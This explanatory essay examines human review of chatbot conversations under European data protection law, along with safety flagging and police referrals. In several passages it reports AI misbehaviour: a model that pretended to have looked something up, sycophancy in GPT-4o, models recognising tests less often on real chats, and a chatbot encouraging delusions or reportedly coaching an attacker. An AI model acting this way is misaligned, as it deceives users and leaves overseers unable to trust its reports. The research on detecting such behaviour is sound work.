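The people described in a chat are even harder to reach. If a user tells a chatbot about his mother-in-law's diagnosis, he has shared her health data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. He can give explicit consent to the use of his own health data but not hers. The provider has no practical way to ask her, because it may not know who she is and finding out would intrude further on her privacy. It therefore needs another legal basis, and her only protection comes from limits on what reviewers see.

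### Gemini's warning

Google asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Christakis considers this the most candid disclosure among the five chatbots he compared. It tells people in one sentence what human review means for them, and they can act on it. But he quotes it from Google's privacy page for Gemini, which many users will never open. It is also less unusual than he suggests, since King and colleagues found that OpenAI gave similar advice.

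Google's warning comes close to something European regulators have rejected. In May 2024 the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, a group of regulators coordinating their inquiries into the chatbot, reported that fairness means "there should be no risk transfer" from the company to its users. A company may not use a clause in its terms to make users responsible for what they type. But Google's warning only gives advice, and nothing in it releases Google from its duties if the user ignores it.

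The wording of Google's warning matters less than how Google uses it. The warning is useful information if Google also limits what reviewers see. But if a user complains that a contractor read about her miscarriage and Google replies that it told her not to mention it, Google is using the warning to transfer risk to her, which the taskforce rejected. Typing something after a warning also does not amount to explicit consent to human review of health data.

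The advice is also difficult to follow. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and divorce because they need help, and leaving out the confidential details will often make the answer useless. Gemini can also draw on connected apps, which may hold confidential emails that the user never typed into the chat. The advice can't help the mother-in-law either, because only her son-in-law sees it. Google similarly advises people to ask permission before recording others in Gemini Live. Asking is polite, but this advice leaves the user to protect people whose data Google will process.

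### Opt-in or opt-out

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in before companies train on people's chats. They argue mainly that most people keep the default, so an opt-out setting mostly reflects the company's choice. Users who opt in have made a decision, and a company that needs their agreement has a reason to explain what it does.

The case for an opt-out is that it produces more data and a more representative sample. Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, found that people were more willing to share a conversation if they found the service beneficial, already owned a voice assistant, or did not consider the conversation sensitive. An opt-in sample would therefore probably contain too few sensitive conversations and too few from sceptics, which is a serious drawback if a chatbot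 gives its worst answers to people in distress.

The size of the error depends on how much the groups differ. If group g makes up a share w of all conversations, agrees to review at rate c, and gets bad answers at rate f, reviewers will measure a failure rate of

F = Σ(w·c·f) / Σ(w·c)

Suppose that 10 percent of conversations are sensitive and the chatbot fails in 8 percent of them, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The true failure rate is 2.6 percent. If users agree to share 5 percent of the sensitive conversations and 20 percent of the others, reviewers will measure a failure rate of about 2.2 percent. The chatbot will look better than it is, and collecting more conversations in the same way won't correct the error.

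Statistical weighting can correct part of this bias. If the provider knows from an automatic count that 10 percent of conversations are sensitive, it can give more weight to the few sensitive ones that users share and recover the figure of 2.6 percent. This works only if the sensitive conversations people share resemble those they withhold. A grader who reads a shared chat about hay fever learns little about how the chatbot answers a person considering suicide. The provider also needs enough sensitive examples for a reliable estimate, and many more to find rare failures.

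The argument that opt-out produces a representative sample relies partly on users' ignorance. The sample is representative only if few people opt out, and the surveys suggest that many users don't know enough to make that choice. If providers told everyone clearly that strangers might read their chats, more people would presumably refuse, especially those with the most to hide, and the sample would become skewed in much the same way as an opt-in sample.

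A provider can also ask everyone to choose, without setting a default. The European guidelines recommend giving the options equal prominence in a setup screen, and Apple has asked Siri users for permission on a separate screen since 2019. This would probably get more people to agree than an opt-in hidden in the settings, and each answer would be a real decision. After a conversation goes badly, the provider could also ask whether a person may read it. By then the user knows what the conversation contains, which nobody can know when setting up an account. Conversations collected this way would overrepresent failures, so they couldn't be used to measure how often the chatbot fails, but they would suit graders looking for mistakes to correct.

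When providers review conversations to improve a product, the case for asking users first is stronger than the case for a complete sample. A provider can correct some of the bias that comes from sampling only people who consent, and can pay volunteers for more examples, but a user can't take back what a stranger has already read. The argument for a complete sample is stronger when reviewers are looking for rare and dangerous failures, because the people affected may be the least willing to share those conversations.

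## Which legal grounds support human review in Europe

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her lithium. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so the question suggests a diagnosis she hasn't mentioned. The provider picks the chat for grading, and a contractor checks whether the chatbot warned her that ibuprofen can raise the lithium in her blood to a harmful level. A week later she asks in the same chat how much lithium would be too much. Software flags the message as a possible sign of self-harm, and a safety reviewer opens the chat to find out whether she is worried about her dose or thinking of an overdose.

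The GDPR treats grading and safety review as separate purposes, even though both reviewers read much the same text. The provider must choose a legal basis for each purpose before anyone starts reading. Because the chat contains health data, the provider also needs an Article 9 exception for each.

### Whether the contract covers a reader

In its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB distinguished four common purposes and discussed the legal basis for each.

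| Purpose | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a request | Contract with a registered user; possibly consent if there is no account |
| Improving the assistant, including human review | Not contract; generally consent |
| Recognising users by voice | Explicit consent |
| Personalising content or advertising | Contract, if personalisation is part of the service the user requested; always consent for advertising |

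These guidelines are advice rather than law. They don't cover typed chats, but most of their reasoning applies there too. The provider can rely on its contract with the woman to process her question because it can't answer her otherwise, but it doesn't need a grader to answer her.

The EDPB gives the example of a user who repeats a command three times because the assistant doesn't understand it. Reviewers then correct the transcripts, and the provider adds them to its training data. The EDPB concluded that this processing was not necessary for the contract, because the assistant already works out of the box. People generally sign up for an existing service, not for its future improvement. Mentioning improvement in the terms doesn't change this, since the processing must be objectively necessary for the service.

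The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 80 companies, objected to the draft. *Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2021) argued that improvement is a core part of a voice service because language keeps changing. For example, few people asked for songs by Lil Nas X before 2019, when he became one of the most requested musicians and assistants had to learn the many ways customers pronounced his name. CIPL also argued that customers expect a secure product, so a provider should be able to rely on the contract when it studies accidental activations to reduce them.

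This is a good argument that providers must keep learning from somebody, but it doesn't establish that they need a particular customer's recordings to serve that customer. They could learn the musician's name from volunteers. The EDPB kept its position on contract in the final text. CIPL had understood the draft to require consent for human review, but the final text requires only "another legal basis".

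Contract is not much better suited to human review for safety, because the chatbot can answer the woman's question, or decline to, without a person reading it. This holds even though the provider's terms probably forbid some uses of the chatbot and she might be glad that somebody was looking out for her.

### Consent and the rule on devices

Consent can support human grading of a user's chats if the provider clearly asked whether people could read them and the user agreed. It is a poor basis for safety review, because anyone planning to misuse the chatbot could refuse or withdraw consent, and the provider would then have to stop reviewing their chats.

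The EDPB's preference for consent comes largely from another law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Under its Article 5(3), a company needs consent to store information on a user's device or to access information stored there. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for what is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested.

If the woman speaks her question to a voice assistant, the provider obtains a recording from her device. The second exception covers this as long as the provider uses the recording to answer her, but it does not cover obtaining the recording for grading, which requires her consent. When the provider asks for consent, it has to explain what it will later do with the recording, so the EDPB considered consent the most suitable GDPR basis for those later uses too. Otherwise a company could use data under a looser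 rule than the one that governed their collection.

CIPL disputed nearly every step. It argued that an assistant is software, not a device, and that the provider doesn't access anything on the device, because the user sends her speech to the server as she would a search query. It also accused the EDPB of ranking consent above the other legal bases, although they have equal status under the GDPR. In the final text, the EDPB accepted that an assistant is software but answered that it always operates through a physical device. It was cautious about legitimate interests, writing that relying on them could "in certain cases" undermine the protection for devices.

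CIPL's comparison with a search query fits chatbots better than the voice assistants CIPL was defending. People choose to send a typed question, unlike speech recorded in an accidental activation. The rule on devices is therefore a weaker reason to require consent for grading typed chats, and a provider that wants to avoid asking for consent will usually rely on legitimate interests.

### The legitimate-interests test

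In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) confirmed, as CIPL had argued, that the GDPR doesn't rank the legal bases. It also confirmed that legitimate interests can support both developing and deploying a model. A provider that relies on this basis must pass a three-part test: it has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected do not override it.

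The provider in Lyon can easily name an interest in grading, because a wrong answer about lithium could put someone in hospital. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could outweigh those of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it.

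Human review counts as necessary only if no less intrusive method would work about as well. To test whether the chatbot knows about lithium and ibuprofen, the provider could ask a pharmacist to write fifty questions about drug interactions and grade the answers, without opening anyone's chat. Those questions would miss mistakes the pharmacist didn't think to test for, which are hard to find without real conversations. Even when real conversations are needed, the provider has to justify everything it shows the grader. A grader checking a warning about ibuprofen has no obvious need for a summary of the woman's earlier chats.

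The last part of the legitimate-interests test weighs the provider's interest against the user's. Health data count heavily on the user's side, as does the likelihood that she didn't expect a stranger to read them. Under the EDPB's opinion, meeting the duty to inform users about a use of their data is not enough by itself to show that they reasonably expected it, which makes it harder for a provider to rely on having disclosed the review. The provider's case is stronger if the reviewer could not recognise the user, the copy is kept only briefly, and the user could easily have refused.

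Under Article 21(1), a person who exercises the right to object must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling grounds. CIPL therefore overstated the right when it called it "unconditional". A provider that lets users turn off training without giving reasons offers more than this minimum, which should count in its favour.

Legitimate interests could support grading a redacted extract if the user had seen a clear notice and an easy way to refuse, but they are a much less convincing basis for grading a whole medical conversation from a user who had seen neither. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, expects labels on training data to be accurate and limited to what the system needs. A grader can record "missed drug interaction" without adding "bipolar user", which would create new health data.

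Safety review has a stronger case than product improvement because protecting the woman's life is a weightier interest. Software may not be able to tell a worried patient from a suicidal one, and a reviewer who sees the earlier question about ibuprofen has a better chance of doing so. But reading the chat is necessary only if the reviewer can then do something useful. If the only possible response is to show her a crisis line number, the chatbot could do that immediately without anyone reading the chat. If the provider later wants to use the flagged chat to train its software, it has to repeat the test for that purpose.

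### Legal obligations and emergencies

A company can rely on a legal obligation only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a duty under American law is not enough. No such law requires anyone to grade this woman's chat, although the EU's AI Act requires some providers to monitor risks. A valid court order could require the provider to search for her chat and hand it over.

The EDPB gives the example of someone who buys a television by voice and then asks the company to delete their data. Tax law may require the company to keep proof of the purchase. The company may keep only what the law requires, for no longer than necessary, and it can't use the record for anything else without another legal basis. By the same reasoning, a provider that has to preserve a chat for the police can't rely on that duty to have a grader review it.

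If a safety reviewer discovers that a user has taken an overdose, the provider can rely on the user's vital interests as the legal basis for calling for help. That basis is meant for emergencies and would not justify searching everyone's chats to find them.

### Health data that nobody asked for

The provider can't avoid needing an exception under Article 9 just because it never asked the woman about her health. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice held that the company's intentions make no difference. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set unless an exception covers it. A long chat that mentions lithium once, among questions about train times and a birthday present, fits that description closely.

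Providers also cannot treat such chats as rare accidents. If 5 percent of conversations included something about a user's health, a grader who read 40 conversations a day would see an average of two of them daily. Even with a filter that caught nine out of ten, the grader would still see one every five days on average.

Explicit consent is the most practical exception for grading, and a provider could ask for it when it wants to use a particular conversation. The other exceptions are narrow. A private chat is not information that a user has "manifestly made public". The vital-interests exception applies only if the user is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing questions about her medication can generally consent. The substantial-public-interest exception requires a basis in EU or national law.

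Reading conversations for safety is therefore easier to justify under Article 6 than grading them, but harder to justify under Article 9. Asking for explicit consent would defeat much of the purpose of safety review, and there may be no national law to rely on. Opinion 28/2024 does not help, because the EDPB left special-category data out of it.

Providers can counter with a 2019 Court of Justice ruling that a search engine need not check every page for sensitive data in advance and has to apply the prohibition when somebody asks it to remove a link. A chatbot provider can't check every message before receiving it either, so this is a reasonable defence for receiving and answering the message. The defence is much weaker once the provider has selected the chat and given it to a person to read, because by then the provider has had a chance to look for health data and remove them.

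A voice recording counts as special-category biometric data only if the company uses the voice to identify someone uniquely. A grader who only corrects a transcript is not identifying the speaker, but the words may still reveal an illness, and health data is also a special category.

### Contractors and reviewers outside Europe

The provider doesn't need a separate legal basis to hire an outside firm to grade conversations, because the firm acts as its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between them. The firm must follow the provider's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, keep the data secure, accept audits, and delete or return the data when the work ends. It also needs the provider's permission to bring in subcontractors, which matters when one company recruits freelancers through another. If the firm kept a user's chat to train its own model, it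 would become a controller and would need its own legal basis.

The EDPB considers security especially important in human review because the recordings are sensitive and providers often outsource the work. It also told controllers to maintain the required level of protection when they use services outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

If a provider's contractor has graders in Manila, letting them view a chat on screen counts as a transfer even if the file stays on a server in Dublin. The provider can make the transfer if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately. Otherwise, it normally signs standard contractual clauses with the contractor and checks that local law, including the authorities' powers, would allow the contractor to comply with them.

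Standard clauses offer little protection unless someone checks that they are followed. The former Microsoft contractor in Beijing, for example, could have worked under well-written clauses. The provider remains responsible for its choice of firm, so it needs to know where the graders work and who else can see their screens.

### When a nameless chat is still personal data

Providers might try to avoid many of these rules by arguing that a contractor who sees no name does not receive personal data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted part of that argument in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*.

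The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, organised the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names, and kept the information linking each code to a person. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

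The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) found two errors in the lower court's decision. First, the lower court had required the EDPS to examine the content, purpose and effects of the comments before concluding that they related to their authors. The CJEU considered this unnecessary because a personal opinion expresses its author's thinking and is closely linked to that person. Second, the lower court had assessed the duty to inform from Deloitte's perspective. The CJEU sent the case back for a new decision.

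The EDPS lost on the remaining point. It had argued orally that the controller's perspective comes first and that identification was reasonably possible because the SRB kept the identifying information (EDPS, 2025). The CJEU held instead that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) explains that they are not personal for a recipient that cannot reverse the pseudonymisation or identify the person in another way, such as by cross-checking with other information.

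If a grader received only the question about lithium and ibuprofen under a random code, the chat might not be personal data for the grading firm. If the grader also saw that the user lives in Lyon, teaches the oboe and has twins, a short search might identify her. Because ChatGPT's reviewers see the memory summary, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the material they review is never personal data. The chat remains personal data for the provider as long as the provider can link it to her account, even if the grader can't identify her.

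The provider has a duty to inform the woman when it collects her data. The CJEU therefore judged whether the person was identifiable from the controller's perspective at the time of collection. Otherwise a company could collect someone's data without mentioning the recipients, remove her name a month later, and claim that it had never needed to tell her. The SRB case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but the findings also apply under the GDPR, according to De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’*.

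Constantin concluded from the judgment that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, even if a contractor could not work out who wrote them. This conclusion is right about the timing, but the judgment doesn't settle how explicit the information must be. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company to name the recipients of personal data or their categories. "Service providers" is a category, but few users would realize from it that a person may read about their medication. The GDPR also requires information to be clear and intelligible, which is the better argument for mentioning human readers plainly.

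### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to test OpenAI's legal basis. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats, and the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban in April on several conditions, including that OpenAI stop citing its contract with users as the basis for training on their data and rely instead on consent or legitimate interests. If OpenAI chose legitimate interests, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required it to give users an easily accessible way to object. OpenAI chose legitimate interests and provided an opt-out form.

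The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The decision did not rule out legitimate interests as a basis for training. OpenAI's earliest draft of a risk assessment dated from February 2023, and its assessment of legitimate interests was undated. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a major consumer service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes people's data and cannot wait until its product succeeds.

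Of the total, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information for users and others, and the lack of age checks. Constantin attributes all €9 million to the missing legal basis. Another €320,000 was for failing to report the bug to the Garante, and €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out a public information campaign the Garante had ordered.

The decision was about training rather than human review, but it also mentions the contractors who categorised OpenAI's data. OpenAI told the Garante that it instructed them to keep personal information out of the set used to refine its models. Contractors can follow that instruction only by reading the personal information first, so the safeguard makes the models less likely to repeat it but doesn't prevent contractors from seeing it.

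On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Ireland's authority had become OpenAI's lead regulator on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its formal proceedings but before it imposed the fine. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which it called soft law but also an authoritative guide. The Garante had argued that it could still punish completed violations, but the court found no legal basis for treating those violations differently.

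In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga criticise this reasoning. They doubt that Ireland has power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there. If it doesn't, no authority may be able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. They also warn that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape a fine in the same way by setting up an EU office shortly before an authority issues one.

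The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) noted in the spring that the Garante might appeal. The Garante says it has "temporarily" removed the decision from its website. Because the court never reached the merits, a provider can't cite the annulment as evidence that its legal basis is sound, and a regulator can't cite the fine as settled law. Having proof that predates the processing, as the Garante demanded, is still a sensible precaution, since a provider that writes its assessment after a complaint will have trouble showing that it ever weighed users' interests.

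### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, partly to reduce legal uncertainty for AI developers, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports. One amendment would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI if they pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. Another would create an exception for special-category data that remain in AI training or operation despite efforts to keep them out. The Commission also proposed making the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding the data can identify the person.

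For the woman in Lyon, the first change would mostly confirm what providers already argue, while strengthening her right to refuse. The exception for leftover sensitive data would matter more, because the case for reading her chat is weakest under Article 9. But a chat about medication probably would not count as leftover data if the provider had chosen it for a grader.

The proposed GDPR amendments are separate from the AI Act changes on which the European Parliament and EU governments reached a political deal in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). Providers have to comply with the existing GDPR until the Parliament and the governments adopt the amendments.

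### When the GDPR itself calls for a person

Suppose the software flags the woman's second question and then automatically closes her account or sends a report to the police. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A police visit would qualify, and permanently losing an account that holds years of work might too, but losing a free chatbot for an afternoon probably wouldn't.

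A company may still make such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company needs the person's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards.

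The person who intervenes must have the authority to change the outcome and must actually consider the case. An employee who approves every flag in two seconds doesn't satisfy Article 22. One who sees only the flagged sentence can't tell that the woman first asked about ibuprofen, so a fair review may require reading more of her chat than a grader should see. Article 22 doesn't support grading, because grading involves no decision about her.

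## Review that users cannot refuse: safety checks, police and courts

If software marks a ChatGPT conversation as dangerous, a person can read it even if the user has switched off training. The training setting covers only improvement review. Providers keep safety review outside it because the people they most want to find would be the first to opt out.

This exception existed before Anthropic began training on consumers' chats by default. An archived version of its *Privacy Policy* let the company use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, at a time when it otherwise trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in or sent feedback.

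### From a flag to a reader

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Software first checks what users type and upload, and how they behave. Some of these tools are simple, such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Classifiers and reasoning models assess what a message means.

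A trained reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. A safety reviewer may therefore see more than a grader does. The company must also be able to trace the conversation to an account, because it may need to close that account. Unlinking chats from accounts, the main protection in improvement review, can therefore at best delay identification here.

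The reviewer can dismiss the flag, have the account banned, or refer the case for deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and banned users can appeal. If the user is a teenager in acute distress whose parent has linked their accounts, OpenAI may alert the parent without sharing the conversation. If someone else appears to be in credible and imminent danger, OpenAI notifies the police.

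In October 2026 OpenAI announced some measures that do not require human review. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. This means no stranger has to read the chat, but also that a thriller writer can lose one without anyone having considered the context. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or published how many accounts it pauses or bans.

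Someone whose chat a reviewer read and dismissed as harmless normally never finds out, whereas a banned user at least knows that something happened. Christakis recommends that providers notify users, where feasible, when they escalate a conversation for review, or give them a log of the kinds of access that have taken place. A provider can't warn a suspect while it is deciding whether to call the police. But a notice sent some months after a reviewer had cleared the user would endanger nobody, and it would give outsiders a first idea of how often the software wrongly flags chats.

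A flag also extends how long the provider keeps a conversation. Anthropic normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. There is a case for keeping them longer, because dangerous behaviour may show only in attempts made months apart, and a score reveals less than a transcript. But the score can remain for five years after the text is deleted. If the software misjudged a novelist's murder scene in 2026, the mistaken score could still be on file in 2032, when nobody could reread the scene to correct it.

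### Does oversight need real conversations?

Safety teams and graders both argue that invented tests miss what happens in real use. The best-known evidence is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. By OpenAI's account, its standard tests before the release looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It later wrote that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

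This shows that a company can learn things from real use that its own tests missed, but not that employees have to read private chats to do so. The expert testers judged their own conversations, software counted the ratings in the trial, and users posted examples in public after the release. OpenAI could have caught the fault without reading anyone's private chats, by testing for sycophancy or taking its testers' unease more seriously.

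The case for reviewing real chats is stronger where users won't post the evidence themselves. Someone whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged for three weeks may not recognise the encouragement as a fault, and a bereaved family may not have access to the account. A tester would also struggle to invent three weeks of such conversation.

In December 2025 OpenAI's researchers described a way to test models on real chats with much less human reading. They removed the last reply from de-identified ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write its own. Another model then checked the new replies for deception and other misbehaviour. The method exposed a fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had looked something up. Models were also less likely to recognise tests based on real chats than tests using prompts made up by researchers.

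Here the real conversations were valuable, and software could scan nearly all of them. People presumably had to examine some of the suspicious replies, because a program that screens for deception in general can't explain a new kind by itself. Having people read a few chats selected for a reason is easier to justify than giving a grader a daily quota of chats to review.

How many chats people would have to read without such help depends on how rare the failure is. If it occurs in a share p of conversations and reviewers read n of them at random, the chance that they see it at least once is

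P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, reviewers who read 10,000 chats have a 63 percent chance of seeing it, and they would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. If the company reads only the chats of people who agreed to review, the failure may be rarer in that sample, say one in 50,000, if people in distress tend to refuse. Reading 10,000 chats would then give only an 18 percent chance of seeing it, and a 95 percent chance would require about 150,000. Reviewers who found nothing could easily conclude that the chatbot was safe, even though their sample left out many of the people most likely to experience the failure.

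These rates are invented, but the difficulty is real, and it is the best argument for letting safety review include people who have refused improvement review. It is a weaker argument for having people read the chats. Suppose software scans every chat and selects 1 percent, and this selection contains 80 percent of the failures. One in 125 of the selected chats then shows the failure, so people need to read only about 375 chats, instead of 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

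The software has two drawbacks. It has to process everyone's conversations, including those of people who would rather it didn't. It also misses the remaining fifth of the failures, which may be of a kind it wasn't built to recognise. The obvious way to look for these is to have people read a small random sample, though a small sample finds only fairly common faults.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI disclosed its policy on police referrals in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about users in crisis. OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might tell the police if the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that readers were furious to learn that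 OpenAI was scanning their chats and might report them.

Six months later OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

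She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and reviewers had then considered a referral, but had not found the credible and imminent planning that the company required. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

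The monitoring worked in this case, although the case is often treated as an argument for more of it. Software flagged the right person and people read what she had written. If anything went wrong, it was the decision that followed, and reading more strangers' chats would not have improved that decision. A referral might not have prevented the attack. The local police already knew of her, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI may also have lost track of her by banning her account, since she could carry on under another one.

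OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company may find a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. That is probably right, but OpenAI now knows what happened. It is harder to know how many similar accounts belong to people who will never hurt anyone.

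### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI has given only one figure, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they helped disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give the countries, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these details.

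In one of two cases known in some detail, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff. Officers then visited the woman, who had saved many threatening messages he had sent her directly. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. This is about as good a result as a referral can have, because the threat had a named target and the police could confirm it without relying on the chat.

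The other case is less clear. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released under electronic monitoring. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

In Florida the police received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian lawyer complains of the same omission. OpenAI justifies human review by saying that a message can't be understood out of context, yet investigators in both cases apparently worked from half of a conversation. The replies might show that the user was playing a part in a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him, so a company that sends the police only the user's half also leaves out evidence about its own product. The replies matter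 in Canada too, where media reports in September 2026 suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

Anthropic also makes referrals. The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company voluntarily reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to its chief executive. He adds that it has published no threshold for making such reports.

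### False alarms and people who stop asking

Very few of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT are planning a murder, so even accurate software would be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, and the software flags 90 percent of these people and one in a thousand of everyone else. Among 900 million users, it would flag 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones.

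That list would be unacceptable to send straight to the police, so someone has to read the flagged chats first. Suppose the reviewers recognise all 810 dangerous users and wrongly report only one in a thousand of the others. The police would still receive about 900 harmless names, more than half of the total. OpenAI's real figures must be different, since it made some 200 referrals in a quarter. But the example shows that most of the intrusion falls on harmless users who are never reported. Reviewers would read the private conversations of about a thousand of them for each harmless person reported to the police.

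A mistaken police visit can do serious damage. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* summarises the main worries, including that armed officers with little training in calming people down may make a mental health crisis worse, and that a malicious person could type threats in someone else's name to send police to that person's home. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes families.

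The other objection is that fear of being reported by the chatbot may silence people who should talk to someone, such as a man frightened by his own violent thoughts. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Florida case, compares this with the American *Tarasoff* case, in which California's supreme court held in 1976 that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Therapists raised the same fear about confidentiality then. But a therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess the danger, and can respond with treatment, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript and can do little beyond closing the account or calling the authorities.

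No one seems to have measured how many chatbot users keep quiet for this reason. OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases to police is a sensible response to the risk, since those users are the most likely to need help and don't endanger anyone else. But the decision can help users speak frankly only if they know about it, and a person in crisis is unlikely to have read the policy.

### Who must report what

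American law allows a provider to disclose a user's data voluntarily in an emergency but, as APPSO notes, sets no specific safety standard for deciding when. Each company therefore sets its own. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which American providers must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, although the law does not make them search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. An earlier OpenAI report explains that several reports can concern one user or one image, but this is still far more information than the 200 referrals. The centre reviews the reports and passes them to the police. Software can find known images by their fingerprints, without a person looking through chats.

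In Europe, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a private exchange with a chatbot counts as hosting. The Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so the duty begins only once a provider becomes aware of such information.

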